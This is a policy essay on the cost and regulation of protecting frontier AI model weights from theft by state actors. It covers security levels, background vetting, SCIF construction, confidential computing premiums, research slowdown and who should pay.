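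Governments also have reason to hold back because they use software flaws to spy. When the NSA finds a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about, officials decide whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for spying on others. A lab may therefore run software with a flaw that the agency knows about and has chosen not to reveal. As models get better at finding such flaws, labs will depend less on the government to find them, but they will still need its help to learn what foreign spies are planning.

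### Should the law demand more?

Anne Neuberger, who led intelligence operations at the NSA and later advised President Biden on cybersecurity, told the Financial Times that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She said that what the companies spend on protecting their models doesn't match what they say about the models' dangers. Anthropic's admission that no frontier developer can stop state attackers supports her view. If years of voluntary effort haven't brought any company to the security level they need, another voluntary promise probably won't either.

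Competition strengthens the argument for a law. Rosen writes that better security would require measures such as isolated systems, tighter control of suppliers and less access for employees. These measures could slow a lab's research, but a law would slow its rivals too.

The usual objection to an isolation rule is that companies abroad wouldn't have to obey it. If isolation slows American labs by three months and Chinese developers are seven or eight months behind, the rule would use up a large part of the lead it is meant to protect. That calculation leaves out the possibility of theft, which would erase the lead over whoever stole the model. But the objection is fair when a strict rule covers every model a lab owns.

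A second objection is that a long list of requirements can produce more paperwork than security, as some defense contractors found. For AI, specialists also still disagree about which measures work against a state. If Congress had written RAND's 2024 benchmarks into law, labs might now be buying decoy weights files that many of RAND's experts considered useless.

Mandatory reporting also creates a new target, because a regulator that collected each lab's network diagrams and known weaknesses would hold the information a foreign intelligence service wants. The New York Times reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using an AI tool called Artex to get into sensitive networks at the CIA and FBI (The Jerusalem Post). If those agencies can't protect their own systems, labs have good reason to hesitate before sending them a list of security weaknesses.

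These objections count heavily against a law that orders every lab to reach SL4 or SL5 by a certain date, but much less against a narrower law. Congress could require each lab to state publicly which attackers it expects to stop, let an independent team try to disprove that claim, and report any theft of weights to the government even if nobody has been hurt. The testers could keep their detailed findings at the lab and publish only whether the claim held up. A lab that expected to stop only criminals would have to tell its customers, including government agencies.

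A shortage of assessors held back outside certification of defense contractors. A shortage would matter less for AI labs, because the White House accord covers only six companies. But few people outside the intelligence agencies know how to imitate an OC4 operation, and the labs are already trying to hire those who do.

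## What the protection would cost

As of early December 2026, no public source appears to give an itemized price for bringing a frontier lab to SL4 or SL5. The closest is Nevo's 2025 remark that full-scale SL5 data centers would take "tens of billions in funding". Nevo was describing sites that the government would own and companies would help run, like the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

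Nevo doesn't break the figure down, and most of it would presumably pay for chips, buildings and power that a lab needs anyway. If a secure center cost $30 billion and security made it 25 percent more expensive than an ordinary one, security would account for $6 billion.

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, part of the "AI 2027" scenario, estimated that a leading lab would need about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government help, but gave no budget. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want Congress to spend at least $84 million a year on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing office. The office could then help pay for security work at labs, but the money would also have to cover all its other work.

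### What governments and banks spend

The US government spent more than $18.39 billion on protecting classified information in fiscal year 2017, according to the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018), up from $16.89 billion the year before (ClearanceJobs). These totals are rough. The Information Security Oversight Office, which compiles them, said in its *2016 Annual Report* that it would improve how it collects the data.

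Contractors' security costs are much lower than the government's. The Federation of American Scientists reported a cost of $1.2 billion for protecting information held by industry, apparently for fiscal year 2011, when the government's own cost was $11.36 billion. In 2017, the Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement B* counted 3,888 contractor sites approved to store classified material. Dividing the $1.2 billion by that count gives about $310,000 per site a year. This is a weak guide for an AI lab, because the cost and the site count are about six years apart and a typical site is probably far smaller than a frontier lab.

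Large banks are a better comparison. JPMorgan Chase told shareholders in 2019 that it spent nearly $600 million a year on cybersecurity and had more than 3,000 people working on it. Bank of America's chief executive said in 2021 that the bank spent over $1 billion a year. Both banks have far more employees and customers than any lab, but neither has any one file that a foreign government might spend $1 billion to steal.

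### A budget for an imaginary lab

Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, 500 of them in sensitive research. It spends $10 billion a year on research, including $6 billion on computing. It wants SL4 for its best weights and SCIF-grade offices for the 500 researchers. The estimate covers the full yearly cost of that protection, including whatever the lab already spends on it. It spreads the cost of construction over ten years and of the first round of vetting over five.

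RAND's benchmark for SL3 calls for a security team of 5 percent of staff, which here means 150 people. The high estimate is twice that. The assumed cost per person is $400,000 to $600,000 a year, including benefits and equipment. This is plausible given that OpenAI advertised a senior investigator's job with a base salary of up to $500,000.

**Vetting.** Government vetting fees are small. DCSA (2025), the agency that runs US background investigations, lists a price of $5,890 for the investigation behind a Top Secret clearance, or $6,361 for faster service. Continuous vetting costs $83.40 per person a year. Vetting 500 people would cost about $2.9 million at the start and $42,000 a year afterward. A lab can't order these checks itself, so the fees are only a proxy for the price of private vetting. Private vetting could cost more, and it could find less because private investigators can't search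 many government records.

*What Sponsoring a Clearance Actually Costs a Company*, an article on a clearance jobs site, points out that the wait for a clearance can cost far more than the fee. Suppose the lab brings in 100 new people a year for sensitive work, each costing $1 million a year in pay and other expenses. If each is half as useful during an eight-month wait, the lab loses about $33 million a year, more than 50 times their clearance fees. The high estimate includes this loss, but the low one assumes that new people can do useful work while they wait.

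**Offices.** Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) puts the cost of a large SCIF at around $500 per square foot and says smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says the cost frequently passes $500. Assuming 150 to 250 square feet per researcher, the offices would cost the lab $37.5 million to $125 million to build. Guards and upkeep would add an assumed 10 percent of that each year.

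Much of the cost of building secure offices comes from security oversight of the builders. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) gives a 7,500-square-foot example in which ordinary office space costs $252 per square foot. SCIF construction adds 80 percent of that base cost and security oversight adds another 90 percent of it, for a total of about $681. Radio shielding raises the total to about $883. The guidance expired in 2014 and prices have risen since, so shielded offices would probably cost more than $1,000 per square foot today. But even if the true cost of offices is twice the high estimate, the difference would add only $25 million a year.

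**Hardened computing** is the largest and least certain direct cost. Creative Strategies' *Confidential AI* estimates that cloud customers in regulated industries pay 20 to 30 percent extra for confidential computing, which the consultancy calls a working estimate. That is the premium for renting protected chips, so it leaves out shielded buildings and armed guards. The low estimate of this cost applies a 20 percent premium to a tenth of the lab's computing, and the high estimate applies 30 percent to half of it.

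**Attack exercises.** A three-month exercise in which ten professionals attack the lab would cost $1 million, at $400,000 a year per person. The low estimate includes two such exercises a year. The high estimate includes four, which is how often Nevo wants US intelligence agencies to test important AI systems. It assumes each exercise costs $5 million, half the maximum budget of an OC4 operation.

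| Yearly cost | Low | High | Sourced inputs | Assumed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | $60 million | $180 million | 150 people, from RAND's benchmark | 300 people in the high case; cost per person |
| Vetting | $1 million | $35 million | Government fees; eight-month wait | 100 new people a year; work lost while waiting |
| SCIF-grade offices | $8 million | $25 million | $500 or $1,000 per square foot | Space per person; upkeep |
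| Hardened computing | $120 million | $900 million | 20 or 30 percent premium | Computing budget and the share to protect |
| Attack exercises | $2 million | $20 million | Four a year in the high case | Two a year in the low case; price of each |
| **Total** | **About $190 million** | **About $1.16 billion** | | |

The total is 2 to 12 percent of the lab's research spending. Hardened computing accounts for most of it in both cases, so the lab would save the most by keeping its most valuable weights on fewer machines. Less thorough background checks would save almost nothing.

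These figures don't cover SL5, which would require the lab to write or replace much of its software and to buy devices that nobody makes yet.

### Lost research speed

Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of security is slower work. Letting fewer employees use a model's weights keeps some from contributing, and dividing up what researchers know means fewer of them look at each problem.

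A 10 percent slowdown can be priced simply as the loss of 10 percent of the research budget. For the imaginary lab, that is $1 billion a year, more than five times the low estimate of direct costs and a little less than the high one.

| Slowdown | How far behind after a year | Research lost | Total with low direct costs | Total with high direct costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | About a week | $200 million | $390 million | $1.36 billion |
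| 10 percent | About five weeks | $1 billion | $1.19 billion | $2.16 billion |
| 30 percent | About three and a half months | $3 billion | $3.19 billion | $4.16 billion |

If security rules slow researchers by 2 percent, the lab should worry at least as much about the price of equipment as about its researchers' time. If the slowdown is 30 percent, almost any tool that makes the rules easier to work with is worth buying. If spending $100 million on better software reduced the slowdown from 10 to 8 percent, the lab would save $200 million in the first year.

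The method probably undervalues time in a close race. A lab expects to earn more from its research than it spends on it, and a five-week delay could make it lose customers or its lead. On the other hand, the strictest rules would apply to only 500 of the 3,000 staff. If those 500 produced a third of the value of the lab's research and worked 30 percent more slowly, the whole lab would slow by 10 percent.

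Nobody seems to have measured how much classified work slows engineers down. In a 2025 talk, Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization common in secret government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI labs. She is informed and wants labs to reach SL5, but she gave no data. Richard Feynman's story of a Los Alamos group that worked faster once it knew the purpose of its work also suggests that compartmentalization slows people down, but it is a single anecdote.

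Secret projects can also be quick. Lockheed designed and built the U-2 spy plane in secret and flew it about eight months after the US government approved the project. The team was small, and its members could talk to each other freely. Secrecy seems to do more harm to people outside the project. The economist Daniel Gross studied about 11,000 American patent applications that the government kept secret during the Second World War, and found that this made it harder for others to build on the inventions.

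These cases suggest that the slowdown depends heavily on where a lab puts its boundaries. It may be small if the lab isolates a whole project, but large if the lab separates people who are solving the same problem.

Protecting weights is likely to be closer to the 2 percent case, because most researchers can do their work without copying the file. Protecting methods could be closer to 30 percent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect security to conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights. Brundage concludes that labs should concentrate on weights and accept that many of their methods will leak.

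Brundage also thinks a company acting alone can't accept a 50 percent slowdown, which for this lab would mean losing $5 billion of research a year. Most individual measures slow research much less, so labs add them gradually. But a lab that adds only the measures it can easily accept may not reach SL4 in time for the models that need it.

The slowdown could shrink as AI does more of the research. Dean expected automation to let a leading lab cut the number of employees who know its newest methods from about 2,000 to 200, and then to around 100. Strict rules for 100 people would disrupt much less human work, though the lab would also have to control what its AI agents can read and send.

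A lab could measure the slowdown by moving some teams to stricter security rules a few months before others and comparing how long similar experiments take. Even a rough measurement would be better than arguing over whether the slowdown is 2 or 30 percent.

### When a measure pays for itself

A security measure is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the expected yearly loss it prevents. Suppose a set of measures costs $1 billion a year and lowers the yearly probability of theft by 20 percentage points, from 30 to 10 percent. They are worth buying if a theft would cause more than $5 billion in losses ($1 billion ÷ 0.2).

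The loss needed to justify the spending rises quickly if the measures work less well than that:

| Yearly cost | Fall of 5 points | Fall of 10 points | Fall of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $390 million (low direct costs, 2 percent slowdown) | $7.8 billion | $3.9 billion | $1.95 billion |
| $1.19 billion (low direct costs, 10 percent slowdown) | $23.8 billion | $11.9 billion | $5.95 billion |
| $4.16 billion (high direct costs, 30 percent slowdown) | $83.2 billion | $41.6 billion | $20.8 billion |

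Nobody knows the probability of theft, before or after a lab adds protection. The rule is still useful because people who apply it to a disagreement about security must say which number they dispute.

A lab should also apply the rule to each step, because the full sum can be worth spending even when part of it isn't. Suppose the first $100 million of that $1 billion lowers the risk from 30 to 15 percent, and the other $900 million lowers it from 15 to 10 percent. The first step is worthwhile if a theft would cost more than about $670 million, but the second is worthwhile only if a theft would cost more than $18 billion.

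Some security measures are worth their cost only in combination. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which draws on a visit to a data center with former special forces operators, reports that data centers often guard well against one kind of attack and poorly against another. If a spy can get in through either the network or a supplier, closing one route may barely reduce the chance of a break-in, while closing both reduces it a lot. The lab then has to compare the cost of both measures with their combined effect.

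During the same visit, one operator said that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the data center, and the site's security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. The team was told that cheap add-ons could stop the simplest versions of the attack. The details are redacted, so outsiders can't check them, and the attack is sabotage, not theft. Still, the add-ons may be a very good bargain. If six months offline cost $250 million and the add-ons cost $1 million a year, they would pay for themselves by lowering the yearly chance of such an attack by 0.4 percentage points.

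### Who should pay

The calculation depends on whose losses it includes. After a theft the lab still has its model, and a spy agency that copied it won't compete for the lab's customers. Brundage notes that if the public never learns of the theft, the company could lose nothing while its users and the country suffer the harm.

Suppose a theft would cost the lab $3 billion but cost society as a whole $30 billion, including damage from hacking and the loss of a military advantage. Security measures that cost $1 billion a year and cut the annual risk of theft by 20 percentage points would save the lab an average of $600 million a year and society $6 billion. The lab would buy them only if someone else paid at least $400 million of the yearly cost or the law required it.

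A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that he thought the company's leaders expected at most a minor penalty for bad security, but feared losing the AI race if they slowed down to improve it. He said this was a guess and that he had no direct knowledge of their thinking.

One answer is to make the labs pay anyway, because they create the risk and earn money from the models. RAND found that security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries all came from a belief that market forces alone weren't enough. But the same rule for every lab would be hardest on smaller ones, because a secure design or a good attack team costs about the same at any size of company. A lab that spent $1 billion a year on research would struggle to find $190 million for security.

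Taxpayers have a stronger reason to pay for protections every lab can use. Labs that each develop their own version of confidential computing all pay for the same research. Brundage suggests public grants, tax credits for chip companies and open-source designs that let employees use a model without being able to copy it. Fist and colleagues want the FBI, NSA and CIA to track spies who target AI companies and help the companies catch them.

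Thiergart suggests rewarding secure labs with cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules. Other customers could end up paying for the cheaper electricity, and the exemptions could harm a data center's neighbors, even if neither reward appears to cost the government anything.

Customers may cover part of the cost. Creative Strategies argues that banks, hospitals and similar buyers will keep paying extra for computing that protects their data. But they are paying mainly to keep their own records private, and a service can do that well without stopping a state from stealing the model.

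The fairest split is probably for labs to pay for their own staff, offices and everyday protection, and for the public to pay for shared research, intelligence and teams that test labs' defenses by attacking them as a state could. Public money for a particular lab should depend on the lab passing security tests, because otherwise taxpayers would be paying for protection that the lab has only promised.

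Governments would find it difficult to compensate labs for lost research speed. A claim that security cost a lab $1 billion in research is harder to check than an invoice for a shielded room, and the lab would have an incentive to exaggerate. A rule that slows all the leading labs by a similar amount is more practical than compensating each one.

### What money can buy quickly

A lab can't reach SL4 within a month, even if it spends $1 billion. Some of the most useful measures take days, but others depend on manufacturing and construction schedules.

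| Time needed | What the lab can get | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks | Security keys, shorter access lists, removal of old accounts and stray copies of the weights | Assumed |
| Several months | Attack exercises, a larger security team, background checks | About eight months for most Top Secret clearances; the rest assumed |
| One to five years | SCIF-grade offices | One to two years for a new one is assumed; contractors generally have four to five years to meet new SCIF rules |
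| Several years | Hardened data centers, chips with the right security features, parts from trusted factories | The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029; Harris and Harris on suppliers |
| Unknown | Sealed devices that can run large models, reliable screening of training data | Both still need research |

Hiring can also take longer than the table suggests. Labs, banks and intelligence agencies all want the same few specialists, so a lab that offers a higher salary may only be taking one from another lab that also needs protection.

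Parts are another bottleneck. Harris and Harris found that many critical data center components were on back-order for years, and that some came largely or entirely from Chinese manufacturers. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70 percent of the world's chips for the small computers that technicians use to manage servers remotely. A lab that doesn't trust those chips has few other suppliers. Harris and Harris suggest that the government guarantee purchases from a new supplier, but a new factory would take years to build.

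Replacing software to reach SL5 would also take time. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* guesses that a list of all the programs researchers at a frontier lab use would be longer than the article itself.

Dean's estimate of 12 months from SL3 to SL5 looks optimistic given these lead times. It assumes that the government makes the work a top priority and that AI has become better than people at cybersecurity. Better AI could speed up rewriting software, but it would help less with chip manufacturing or construction.

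These lead times make it worth paying for some protection before a lab is sure it needs it. IAPS notes that building protection in from the start is also cheaper than adding it later. Delay is expensive too. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100-megawatt US data center a year late would cost more than $500 million over its lifetime, or more than 5 percent of its total value.

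Suppose, with invented construction costs, that hardening a new center from the start adds $100 million. Doing it later costs $500 million and closes the center for six months, which at Carnegie's rate costs roughly another $250 million. Waiting saves $100 million if the lab never needs the protection, but costs about $750 million if it does. Hardening early is therefore cheaper on average if the lab thinks it has more than about a 13 percent chance of needing the protection.
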